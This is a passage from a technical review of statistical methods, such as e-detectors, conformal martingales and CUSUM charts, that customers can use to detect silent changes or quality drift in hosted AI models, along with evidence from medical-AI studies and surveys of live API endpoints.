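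To see why, suppose the customer stops betting as soon as the wealth $W_t$ reaches $1/a$, which happens with probability $p$. The expected wealth is then at least $p/a$. Fair bets can't raise it above the initial 1, so $p$ is at most $a$. If the alarm is set at a wealth of 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. By contrast, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. The customer's wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 while nothing has changed.

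The guarantee requires only that the expected error, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds $m$. The scores can have a distribution of any shape or variance, and they need not be independent. The customer still has to estimate $m$. After a 100-day baseline on the 100-question monitor, setting $m$ two standard errors above the estimated error rate, at 0.208, would cover most estimation errors.

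### Starting a new bet every day

A single bet becomes slower to detect a change the longer the model stays normal. On a day with exactly 20 errors in 100 answers, the wealth falls by 37%, though occasional days with many errors keep the average multiplier at 1. After 30 days with exactly 20 errors each, a starting wealth of 1 has fallen to about a millionth. If accuracy then fell to 76%, the wealth would take about 29 days just to get back to 1.

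Page's CUSUM avoids this problem by restarting at zero. The e-detectors of Shin and colleagues instead start a new bet with one fresh unit at every time step, and keep the old bets running. The monitor can track the total wealth of all the bets or the wealth of the best one. If $L_t$ is now the product of a whole day's multipliers, the two versions are

$$M_t = L_t\,(M_{t-1} + 1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad M_t = L_t\,\max(M_{t-1},\, 1).$$

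The logarithm of the second follows almost the same recursion as a CUSUM.

An alarm at $M_t \ge 1/a$ guarantees an ARL0 of at least $1/a$. By day $t$ the customer has put in $t$ units. The bets are fair at best, so the expected total when the alarm sounds is no more than the expected number of days until then. That total is at least $1/a$, so the expected number of days must be at least $1/a$. The best single bet never exceeds the total, so the same threshold works for both versions. The total reaches it first, so Shin and colleagues recommend using the total when the customer can't calculate a more exact threshold.

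The lack of a known distribution makes detection slower. After a fall in accuracy from 80% to 76%, the logarithm of a bet's wealth grows by an average of

$$100\left(0.24\log 1.2 + 0.76\log 0.95\right) \approx 0.48$$

per day. To guarantee an ARL0 of 938 days, the threshold must be 938, and a bet that starts on the day of the change takes about $\log(938)/0.48 \approx 14$ days to reach it. The ordinary CUSUM takes about 10 days, because someone who knows the distribution can calculate that a threshold of $e^5 \approx 148$ is enough.

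In simulations by Shin and colleagues, the difference in delay was modest. The probability of a 1 in a stream of zeros and ones rose from 0.5 to 0.6, and the target ARL0 was 500. The worst average delay was 91.3 observations for a CUSUM given both values and 123.7 for a generalized likelihood ratio chart that estimated the new value. The delays of the two e-detectors fell between these figures, though they were given only that the new value lay between 0.51 and 0.99. The e-detector that tracks total wealth used the threshold $1/a$, whereas the other three methods used thresholds from simulations of the true process.

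E-detectors handle an unknown shift by averaging the wealth of bets with many values of $\lambda$. Shin and colleagues ran 190 such bets on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's point differentials over eight seasons, with an ARL0 of at least 1,000 games. They defined "normal" as losing by at least one point on average. LeBron James rejoined the team in 2014, and the total-wealth version raised its alarm on March 10, 2015. The best-bet version, with the same threshold, did not raise its alarm until February 2016.

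These detectors need a boundary, such as $m$, between normal and changed behaviour. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes a framework that needs no such boundary, in which the unknown distributions before and after the change belong to the same class.

For a hosted model, the customer should bet on individual answers rather than daily averages. The multiplier must never be negative, even on a day with no errors, so $\lambda$ cannot exceed 1. A daily average varies so little that the best $\lambda$ for it would be well above 1. With $\lambda = 1$, detecting the fall to 76% from daily averages takes about 41 days. Betting on individual answers, however, requires drawing the questions at random from a large pool. With a fixed list, the customer would know when a hard question was coming, and the expected error on that question would exceed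 $m$.

### A long average wait, or no false alarm at all

An ARL0 guarantee still allows early false alarms, but by the same reasoning, the chance of one in the first $n$ days is at most $n \times a$. With $1/a = 938$, this limit is about 3% for 30 days and 39% for a year.

Bounding the chance of ever raising a false alarm is a much stricter guarantee. An e-detector can provide it if all the bets together start with at most one unit, instead of one unit each. For example, the bet that starts on day $j$ can receive $1/(j(j+1))$ units, since these amounts add up to 1. Ville's inequality then applies to the total. But later bets start with less money, so they must grow more. For a 5% bound, a bet that starts on day 100 must multiply its stake by 202,000 to raise an alarm by itself, and one that starts on day 1,000 by about 20 million. Shin and colleagues note that the delay typically grows with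 the logarithm of the date of the change, so it has no upper limit.

The next table compares delays for the fall from 80% to 76%. Each figure for bets is the logarithm of the required growth divided by the average daily growth, assuming the best $\lambda$ for that fall.

| Monitor | Guarantee | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, distribution known | ARL0 of 938 days | 10 days |
| Bets on single answers, $m = 0.20$ | ARL0 of at least 938 days | 14 days |
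| Bets on single answers, $m = 0.208$ | ARL0 of at least 938 days | 23 days |
| Bets on daily averages, $m = 0.20$ | ARL0 of at least 938 days | 41 days |
| Bets on single answers, $m = 0.20$, change on day 100 | 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 26 days |
| The same, change on day 1,000 | 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 35 days |

A customer who investigates each alarm and then resumes monitoring is usually better off with the ARL0 guarantee. The stricter bound suits someone who would act on a single alarm, such as a regulator about to accuse a provider of changing a certified model.

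### Betting on the difference between two models

If the customer can still query the old model, there is no need to know its normal error rate. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send every prompt to both a baseline model and the current one. A scoring function rates each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. If $b$ is the baseline model's score and $b'$ the current model's, the wealth is multiplied by

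$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}.$$

Here $\phi$ is a small neural network whose output stays between −½ and ½. It learns from earlier prompts which scores are typical of each model. Suppose $\phi$ is 0.2 for one score and −0.1 for another. With $\epsilon = 0$, the multiplier is 1.3 if the baseline model gets the first score and the current model gets the second, and 0.7 if the scores are swapped. If the models are the same, both cases are equally likely, so the bet is fair however well the network has learned.

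The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for small differences between the models. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average difference $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$ that any permitted network could produce. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the average multiplier is at most $(1+\epsilon)/e^\epsilon$, which never exceeds 1.

The toxicity experiment used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on unsafe answers and saved at ten points during training. With a 5% limit on false alarms and its tolerance set to zero, the test detected the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs of 2,000 prompts. Detecting versions further from the original took fewer prompts, often only hundreds.

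When both sets of answers came from the same model, the betting test raised one false alarm in 72 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, repeated after every batch of 25 prompts, raised four. This is weak evidence for the betting method. Four is surprisingly few for a test repeated up to 160 times per run, probably because both sets of answers were to the same prompts, which made them more alike than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes.

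In the translation experiments, the test's results depended heavily on the tolerance. Richter and colleagues set it to the change in Llama 3 8B's translation scores when they added worked examples to the prompt. The examples raised the average score from 0.168 to 0.177. Another model, Aya-23-8B, scored 0.297, and the test distinguished it from Llama in nearly every run after 100 prompts. Among the larger models, the examples raised Llama 3 70B's score much more, from 0.079 to 0.121, so the tolerance was larger too. Aya-23-35B scored 0.123, and the test found no significant difference in 600 prompts.

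The baseline model has to answer every new prompt. A company that fine-tunes its own model can keep the old version, and a customer of an open-weight model can run a local copy. After a silent update to a closed model, however, the customer can no longer query the old version and has at best an archive of its answers.

An archive of old answers works if the customer uses each one only once. At 100 comparisons a day, 10,000 archived answers last 100 days. Reusing answers breaks the guarantee, because the archive's average differs slightly from the old model's true average. That difference stays the same on every pass, so the network can learn it and win money from it even when the model hasn't changed.

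The damage can be estimated for answers marked right or wrong. If the archive of $n$ answers is off by one standard error, the best bet increases the logarithm of wealth by about $1/(4n)$ per comparison. One pass through an archive of any size adds about $1/4$ to the logarithm, so wealth reaches 20 after about 12 passes. With 1,000 archived answers and 100 comparisons a day, this takes about four months. A customer can instead use the archive as an ordinary baseline, calculate $m$ from it with a margin for error, and bet against $m$.

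### Charts that use only ranks

A monitor can also avoid assuming a distribution by using ranks. Scores are exchangeable if every order of the same values is equally likely, as with independent draws from an unchanged distribution. The newest of 100 exchangeable scores has a 1% chance of being the highest, whatever the distribution. The monitor converts each new score's rank into a p-value, roughly the share of scores so far that are at least as high, and breaks ties at random. While the scores are exchangeable, these conformal p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

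Each bet on a p-value multiplies the wealth by a function of that p-value that averages 1 between 0 and 1, such as $1/(2\sqrt p)$. With this function, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one close to 1 roughly halves it. The running product is a conformal test martingale, so Ville's inequality applies to it. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weighted version for monitoring deployed AI. The weights can account for a change in a system's inputs, though a monitor that chooses its own prompts rarely needs this.

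*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses ranks to monitor calibration, how well a model's predicted probabilities match what happens. For each forecast, the monitor calculates the probability the model gave to outcomes at or below the actual one. If calibration stays the same, so does the distribution of these probabilities. The monitor bets on their ranks, guided by a histogram of past p-values.

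Farran tested the monitor on 10,000 simulated streams, each with a change after 2,500 observations, and aimed for at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Detector | False alarms | Delay, abrupt change | Delay, gradual change | Delay, change that starts locally and spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farran's monitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 | 6 | 70 |

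ADWIN, an older detector that adjusts its own window length, did better in every column. But it has no guarantee for an unlimited stream, and its 0.9% applies only to the 2,500 observations before the change. Page-Hinkley's short delays come from the few streams in which it had not already raised a false alarm. Farran ran Page-Hinkley with the software library's default settings, which presumably didn't suit the scale of the data.

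Scores from after a change gradually come to look normal, as they do on a self-starting chart. Farran warns that a monitor therefore has limited time to detect a change, and that a long stable history can slow detection because the histogram takes longer to adapt.

Farran's monitor also does not flag a model that has been badly calibrated from the start, since nothing changes. *Bet on Features* (2026) uses betting methods to find such models, and reports that Chronos-2, a popular time-series forecaster, is highly miscalibrated.

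### Charting p-values without betting

Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, show that even a simple chart of p-values has a guaranteed ARL0. Each p-value compares the latest data with normal behaviour, and the alarm sounds when one is at most $a$. By day $t$, the chance of a false alarm is at most $ta$, however the p-values depend on each other. Adding up the chances that the chart is still silent on each day gives

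$$\text{ARL0} \ge \frac{1}{2a} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

If each p-value is also valid given the past, the bound improves to $1/a$. Allowing arbitrary dependence between the p-values therefore reduces the guaranteed run length by at most about half.

The bound can fail if a test ignores dependence within the data behind each p-value. For example, if a test treats a day's 100 answers as independent but the model's accuracy varies from day to day, the test will produce too many small p-values, and neither bound will hold.

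Nguyen and Wang say that the better bound applies when each p-value compares a new, independent sample with the same baseline sample. The bound holds on average over baselines, but not for every baseline. For example, if a chart raises an alarm when a score is higher than all 99 baseline scores, the chance of a false alarm at each measurement is 1% averaged over all possible baselines, and the average ARL0 is at least 100. But for about 14% of customers, the highest baseline score is so low that this chance exceeds 2% and the ARL0 is below 50.

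Nguyen and Wang also construct an EWMA of p-values. Twice this average is a valid p-value for $\lambda$ up to 0.5, however the p-values depend on each other, but the average itself is not. This version can be very slow to raise an alarm. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$, the average is at its normal level of 0.5, and the alarm limit for the doubled average is 0.001. Even if every later p-value were zero, the alarm would take 66 measurements. Their alternative averages, which use negative powers of the p-values, give small p-values more weight and can react faster.

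### When the order of the scores matters

Autocorrelated scores are not exchangeable, because reordering them changes how closely neighbouring scores resemble each other. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested a conformal test martingale on five public streams of real data, including weather, electricity and traffic. They corrected the forecasts of three models, including Chronos-2, with a small filter that learned from recent errors, and used the martingale to monitor the filter's errors.

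With a nominal 5% limit, about 7 of 135 runs should have raised a false alarm, but all 135 raised alarms, some more than 1,000. The software was not at fault, since it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial exchangeable data. Han and Qu also ran e-detectors on the same p-values, and these did no better. At a threshold of 10,000, the median run had 320 alarms, when one to five would be normal.

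Some of those alarms may have been correct, since real weather and traffic do change. A follow-up experiment in *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed that possibility by using simulated data with no change to detect. It simulated a new forecast of the next 96 values at every step, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 target values. With this overlap, the martingale crossed its threshold in 58 or 59 of 60 runs, compared with 2 or 3 when each forecast had its own independent noise. Using only every 96th forecast removed the overlap and restored the guarantee.

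Monitoring a hosted model can easily create the same overlap, as the 48-hour windows did in Chauvin and colleagues' live tracking. A conformal martingale run on those hourly values would probably raise false alarms for the same reason. Using only every 48th value would remove the overlap, but not any slow variation in the endpoint itself.

Han and Qu's monitor also reset part of the filter when it raised an alarm. On the weather stream, these resets made the errors grow out of control in all six runs with two of the forecasting models, while the filter without a monitor stayed stable. A customer whose software automatically switches providers after an alarm should consider what repeated false alarms would do.

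Betting can still be valid on dependent data if, at every step, the expected multiplier given the whole past is at most 1. Bets on ranks violate this condition when scores are autocorrelated, because recent scores help predict the next rank. The bet on error scores stays valid under any dependence that keeps the expected error below $m$. But if the normal error rate averages 20% and rises to 24% for weeks at a time, a bet with $m = 0.20$ wins during those weeks even though the variation is normal.

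Raising $m$ to 0.24 makes the bet fair again, but the monitor can no longer detect a lasting fall in accuracy from 80% to 76%. A fall to 72% would take about 16 days to detect, compared with less than four with $m = 0.20$. The customer could instead predict each day's normal error rate from recent scores and bet against the prediction. But after a real change the prediction would follow the new scores, as it does in a chart of residuals.

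## What happened when such monitors were run on AI systems?

To test a monitor, researchers need to know when the model changed. Several teams have tested CUSUM charts by planting a change in their own data, mostly on medical AI. Surveys of live endpoints lack this information, so researchers can count the alarms but can rarely tell which ones were right.

### Planted changes in medical AI

Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, used a CUSUM to monitor software that screens mammograms for breast cancer. They charted the share of patients classified as negative, which a hospital can calculate without knowing who had cancer. The alarm came within 5 days on average after an abrupt drift of 1.5 standard deviations, and false alarms were 293 days apart.

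For a chart tuned to that shift, with $k = 0.75$ and an ARL0 of 293 days, Siegmund's formula predicts almost the same result, a delay of 4.3 days for a one-sided chart and 4.9 days for a two-sided one. So an AI model's outputs can behave like factory measurements when conditions are favourable.

A drift of 1.5 standard deviations is large, however. Prathapan and colleagues considered a hospital that processes 40 cases a day. If the software normally calls 80% of them negative, one standard deviation is 6.3 percentage points, so a drift of 1.5 is 9.5 points. They expected almost no false alarms in 60 days with suitable settings, but a chart that runs for an average of 293 days before a false alarm has nearly a one in five chance of raising at least one in that time.

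*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) describes a similar test on sensitivity, the share of cancers that the software finds, and concludes that CUSUM quickly detects lasting drops. The test used 200 batches of 1,000 cases, drawn at random from existing data. Because the batches were independent of each other, the test left out the autocorrelation that makes live monitoring difficult. The simulated drift came from a change in the mix of patients. For a hosted model, this would correspond to a change in the prompts, which doesn't occur when a monitor sends the same prompts every day.

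### Forty-eight runs and a short baseline

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) ran a harder test of a CUSUM in *KAISEN*. They simulated patients for 16 diseases, with three random seeds per disease, for a total of 48 runs. Each point on a chart summarized 1,200 patients. The score was a fairness gap between patients with commercial insurance and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes. This gap was the larger of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates between the two groups.

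Roy and colleagues computed each chart's baseline from eight normal points and then monitored another twelve. At point 20, they began to lower the model's scores for sick patients in the disadvantaged group, which widened the gap. They tried three thresholds, each a multiple of the baseline standard deviation.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Changes caught, out of 48 | Mean delay, in points | False alarms | Normal points per false alarm |
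|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.46 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.50 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.87 | 11 | 52 |

The chart missed the change in seven runs at all three thresholds. The detection delays look short partly because they leave out missed changes.

Errors clustered by seed rather than by disease. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from five runs with the same seed, and seven of the eight missed changes came from a different seed. The average was one false alarm per 21 points, but 43 runs had none and the other five had one about every two points.

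Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one population may not work on another. The seed with most of the misses had the noisiest baseline, so their rule set the highest threshold where the change was hardest to detect.

The short baseline is probably another cause of the false alarms. The allowance was about a tenth of a standard deviation, but the mean of eight independent points has a standard error of 0.35 standard deviations. With the middle threshold and an exact baseline, Siegmund's formula gives an ARL0 of about 88 points. If the estimated mean is one standard error too low, the ARL0 falls to 21. The seed that caused the false alarms had a low estimated baseline, at 0.190 against 0.222.

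The same error can make detection look better than it is. If the sum is already climbing before the change, it will cross the threshold soon afterward because of the error, not the change. This may help explain why the chart caught all 16 changes in the seed with the false alarms.

The detection rates depend on the simulated patients and on how large Roy and colleagues made the change, so they are weak evidence about detection on an API. The false alarms are more relevant, because a customer who starts a chart after eight daily scores, with a small allowance to catch slow drift, would have the same problem.

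### One answer at a time

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested charts on three language models in conversations of 100 turns. Each turn updated a set of facts, such as the stock in several warehouses, and asked a question with an exact answer.

When the models saw the whole conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within 20 turns, even when the questions stayed easy. This left no normal period from which to set a chart's baseline. Şenol therefore also ran conversations in which a program replaced the history with a correct summary of the facts. Accuracy no longer collapsed, so he could change the difficulty of the questions at set turns and test whether the charts detected the change.

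A CUSUM of accuracy detected 6 of 18 such changes for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B, counting only alarms within 33 turns. It detected so few partly because the chart plotted averages over 20 turns and ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40. In two of the three kinds of changing conversation, the first change came at turn 34.

Şenol then tried a CUSUM of single answers, with the first 30 turns as a fixed baseline. It caught 14 of 18 changes for Llama and 15 of 18 for Gemma. He designed this version after seeing the first results, so its results are weaker evidence than those of a test planned in advance.

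The better detection also came with false alarms. Şenol had set the threshold on a third model, GPT-4o-mini, for which none of the 12 stable conversations produced an alarm. The same threshold produced false alarms in 3 of 12 stable Llama conversations. If the true false-alarm rate were 5% per conversation, three or more alarms in 12 conversations would occur only about 2% of the time. With so few conversations, even the GPT-4o-mini result is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%.

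Noise was a bigger obstacle than the design of the chart. Each measurement was a single answer, right or wrong. Şenol worked out the smallest fall in accuracy that a windowed average can reliably reveal. If accuracy falls from $p_0$ to $p_1$, and the window covers $W$ turns of $m$ conversations, the fall must be at least

$$\delta \ge \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0 + z_{\beta}\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

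Here $\alpha$ is the chance of a false alarm, $\beta$ the chance of detection, and $z_q$ the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $q$. For an initial accuracy of 80%, a window of 20 turns, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest detectable fall is 24 points with one conversation and 10 points with six. Checking the chart at every turn from 34 to 100 requires a stricter limit, which raises these figures to 38 and 15 points. The changes in Şenol's experiment were only 10 to 30 points. In his simulations of the actual detectors, a single conversation was enough to detect only falls of about 50 points.

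A customer who asks 100 questions a day can detect a much smaller fall. A 20-day window contains 2,000 answers, for which the formula gives a smallest detectable fall of about 2.3 points, before any correction for repeated checks. The low detection rates in the experiment are therefore mainly a result of tiny samples. However, the formula assumes independent answers, and real variation between days would raise the customer's limit.

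Şenol also measured several qualities that can be scored without knowing the right answer. With the full conversation, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, while the text similarity of its repeated replies to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A customer who charted that similarity instead of accuracy would have seen a slight improvement. Agreement between the final answers in those replies fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and long after most of the accuracy was gone.

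ADWIN, one of the detectors in the study, at first never raised an alarm because a programming error had left out a variance term. Şenol found and corrected the error, and his conclusions did not change. But a chart can show no alarms either because the model is stable or because the software is broken, and the only way to distinguish the two is to introduce a change deliberately and see whether the chart detects it.

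### Alarms when the model had not changed

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues monitored two commercial products that read chest X-rays. They could use only the products' outputs, like customers of a hosted model. Neither vendor updated its model during the study, so a new version could not have caused an alarm.

They used a risk-adjusted CUSUM, which allows for differences between patients:

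1. For each finding, such as a mass in the chest, fit a model to the baseline cases that predicts the probability $p$ that the product will report it, given the patient's age and sex.
2. Suppose that the odds of a report have doubled. The probability is then $2p/(1+p)$.
3. Add the log-likelihood ratio for each new X-ray to the sum:

$$\ell = \begin{cases} \log\dfrac{2}{1+p} & \text{if the product reports the finding,} \\[2ex] \log\dfrac{1}{1+p} & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

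4. Run another chart in the same way to test whether the odds have halved.

If $p$ is 0.1, a reported finding adds 0.60 to the sum and an unreported one subtracts 0.10. The amount added is larger when $p$ is smaller, so an unexpected finding counts for more. The same weighting would suit a benchmark whose questions vary in difficulty, with $p$ as the model's usual chance of getting each question wrong.

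Signals appeared for four findings, three from one product and one from the other. Luis and colleagues had used simulation to set the limits so that each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, but they did not correct for the number of charts. Each finding needed two charts, and eighty such charts would produce four false alarms on average. The signals could also reflect changes in the patients that age and sex did not capture. Luis and colleagues present the small number of signals as a sign that such charts can avoid overwhelming staff with alerts. Some of these researchers are affiliated with Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

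The study also lost half of its chart data because the platform kept raw records for only 30 days, and the second hospital group's records were gone before the team could extract them. A customer who wants to investigate a slow drift months after it began would need to keep old answers for longer than that.

False alarms also build up with methods that test each batch separately. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares five common detectors under continuous monitoring. CUSUM is not among them, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and MMD tests are. The worst performer on small batches was the population stability index (PSI), which sorts data into bins and calculates

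$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - b_i)\log\frac{a_i}{b_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the share of new data in bin $i$ and $b_i$ the share of reference data. It gave frequent false alarms on small batches but became much more stable above about 200 samples.

Sampling noise accounts for most of that pattern, because it shrinks as batches grow while the alarm threshold stays fixed. Analysts often raise an alarm at a PSI of 0.2. With ten equally full bins, a large reference set and no change, the batch size times the PSI roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom. A batch of 50 therefore exceeds the threshold by chance about 35% of the time, a batch of 100 about 2% of the time, and a batch of 200 almost never.

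The other detectors fluctuated at every batch size, though the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and MMD tests were more reliable than the PSI when data were scarce. A Bonferroni correction for repeated tests reduced false alarms but often caused more real changes to be missed. An API customer who runs a separate test every day faces the same trade-off.

### Surveys of live endpoints

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Chauvin and colleagues point out that these were explicitly different versions. The study is a reason to re-test an application when moving to a new version, but not evidence that providers change a model without changing its name.

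Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes in models served through APIs using log probability tracking, which compares the probabilities a model gives to its first token. They followed 189 endpoints at ten providers for a combined 42.8 endpoint-years and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, an average of about one per endpoint every 14 months.

The rate of suspected changes varied widely between providers. Fireworks had nine in 4.1 endpoint-years, while OpenAI had none in 6.9, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.43 per endpoint-year. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because anyone can keep a copy of the weights.

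No provider confirmed any of the detected changes. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the companies in June and July 2025 about the changes they had found by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In one case at the provider Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens, and not a new model.

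Chauvin and colleagues had no confirmed changes to learn from, so they chose their alarm rule by judgement. They required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations, and estimated the standard deviation from the previous 100 hourly values. Each value used replies from 48 hours, so the 100 values covered only 147 hours of data, or about three separate comparisons. A standard deviation estimated from so little independent data can be much too small, which would make the 12-standard-deviation threshold easier to reach by chance.

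The rule's other condition, an average log-probability difference above 1.0, gives some protection because it requires a typical token's probability to change by a factor of about 2.7. It also makes the live monitor much less sensitive than the laboratory version, which could detect a single step of fine-tuning. We therefore can't use the high accuracy of log probability tracking on TinyChange to estimate how many live changes this rule missed.

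In their later survey, Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs, which are prompts that leave a model almost evenly split between two answers. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and flagged eight as changed. Together AI's changelog directly corroborated one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, the provider had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters.

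This is the only confirmed detection in the two surveys, and it was an easy one. Together AI had announced the change, so it was not a silent update, though a customer who never read the changelog might have missed it. Two other flagged endpoints, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, served DeepSeek-V3-0324. Together AI had redirected its own version of that model on January 23, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two providers may have made a similar swap, but Together AI's changelog is weak evidence of what its competitors did.

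The alarm rule for border inputs required at least four days of small differences from the reference answers, followed by at least four days of large ones. It therefore had a delay of about four days and would have missed any change that the provider reversed sooner, as in the Grok incident, which lasted a few hours. The rule suits a survey that analyses its data afterwards, but a customer who depends on the model would want to know earlier.

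Neither survey used a CUSUM.

### A cumulative chart in public use

AI Stupid Level uses Page-Hinkley detectors, a relative of the CUSUM, to add up how far each model's daily median score falls below that model's running average. Over 73 days in 2026, covering 1,332 model-days, the detectors raised seven alerts that no other evidence supported, or one for every 190 days of monitoring a model.

Providers changed the version they were serving four times in this period, but AI Stupid Level linked none of these changes to a loss of quality. Because there was no confirmed degradation to detect, its detection rate can't be estimated, a limitation acknowledged in its methodology document. The detectors flag only falls in quality, so the lack of an alarm was correct if the new versions were no worse.

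Some or all of the seven alerts may have detected real changes, because a provider's version identifier can reveal a new build but might not change when a server develops a fault like those that affected Claude in August 2025. If all seven were false, the estimated ARL0 would be 190 days, though with so few alerts the true figure could be from about 90 to 470 days.

The estimate may also be optimistic. AI Stupid Level chose its allowance and threshold by trying different values on its score history. If that history included the same 73 days, the detectors would raise fewer alarms on them than on new data.

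The service has since published these settings. The allowance is 0.01. The threshold is 0.30 for coding and reasoning and 0.50 for tool use, where the sum also has to stay above the threshold for three daily runs. If these numbers are fractions of the full score, as seems likely, a lasting five-point fall adds 0.04 a day to the sum at first. With a long, stable history, the sum reaches 0.30 in about nine days. With only ten days of history, the running average follows the fall more quickly, so the alarm takes 16 days. A one-point fall would trigger an alarm only by chance.

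When every model has the same settings, the false-alarm rate depends heavily on how noisy each model is. The next table applies Siegmund's formula to the settings for coding and reasoning, assuming for simplicity that the baseline is exact and the days are independent.

| Standard deviation of daily medians | Allowance, in standard deviations | Threshold, in standard deviations | ARL0 |
|---|---|---|---|
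| 3 points | 0.33 | 10 | 7,700 days |
| 5 points | 0.20 | 6 | 170 days |
| 8 points | 0.13 | 3.75 | 38 days |

A stable model would almost never trigger a false alarm, while a noisy model would trigger one every few weeks. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation would even out the rates, although estimating the standard deviation also introduces error.

On November 8, 2026, AI Stupid Level was tracking 25 models with three detectors each. All 75 detectors had the minimum ten days of data, and none had fired. The status page is a snapshot, and either stable models or insensitive detectors could explain the absence of alarms. AI Stupid Level publishes its measured false-alarm rates separately in *How often our drift detector is wrong, measured*.

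AI Stupid Level has a faster test for sudden collapses. Every hour, the service gives each model two fixed tasks, twice each. It compares the last 6 and 24 hours with the previous week, and raises an alarm if the score has fallen by at least 12 points and a significance test gives a p-value below 0.01. The service checked this test by inserting 22 falls from 100 to 50 into its recorded scores. The test caught all of them, with a median delay of four hours.

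Detecting 22 out of 22 is good evidence that the hourly test can catch a collapse, since it puts the detection rate above 87% with 95% confidence. But halving a model's score is a drastic change, and the result doesn't show how well the test would detect a fall of 15 points. The test is designed not to flag falls of less than 12 points.

The operator has a commercial interest in the results. It offers a routing service that picks a model for each request and, by default, ranks models with an open alarm behind the others. The service is worth more if customers believe that models often get worse. The published record is somewhat more credible because it gives that belief little support. However, outsiders can't repeat the measurements exactly, because the operator keeps its live tasks and hidden tests secret to prevent providers from training on them.

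### How much evidence would be enough?

The three live monitors watched different endpoints with different measures and rules, so the rates in this table do not measure how often hosted models change.

| Monitor | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Per endpoint-year | Confirmed by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Border inputs | 3.3 | 8 | 2.4 | 1 |
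| AI Stupid Level, daily detectors | 3.6 | 7 | 1.9 | 0 |

The border-input survey found changes almost three times as often as log probability tracking did. The survey's rule may have been more sensitive or less reliable, or the endpoints may have been less stable. Chance could also explain much of the gap, because with only eight suspected changes, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 1.0 to 4.7 a year.

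These counts put an upper limit on the number of false alarms, since there cannot be more false alarms than alarms. Even if all 37 suspected changes in the log probability survey were false, each endpoint would have had fewer than one false alarm a year, which is tolerable for someone watching a few endpoints. The counts put no limit on missed changes, because a change that nobody announced and no monitor flagged is not in the record.

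Confirming that a chart meets its intended false-alarm rate would take much more data. To be 95% confident that the ARL0 is at least 930 days, an analyst would need about 2,800 days of monitoring without a false alarm. That is more than seven years on one endpoint, or four weeks on 100 endpoints if their scores are independent. Even with no alerts, AI Stupid Level's 1,332 model-days could have shown only that the ARL0 was at least about 440 days.

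An analyst can measure a chart's detection rate only on changes that are known to have happened. If a chart caught 14 out of 14, the analyst could be 95% confident that it detects more than 80% of changes of that kind. Announced updates could provide some of these tests. For example, the ten documented releases behind the name deepseek-chat would have given one customer ten tests in nineteen months. But a provider is more likely to announce a new model than a small adjustment, so results on announced updates would probably overstate how well a chart detects silent ones.

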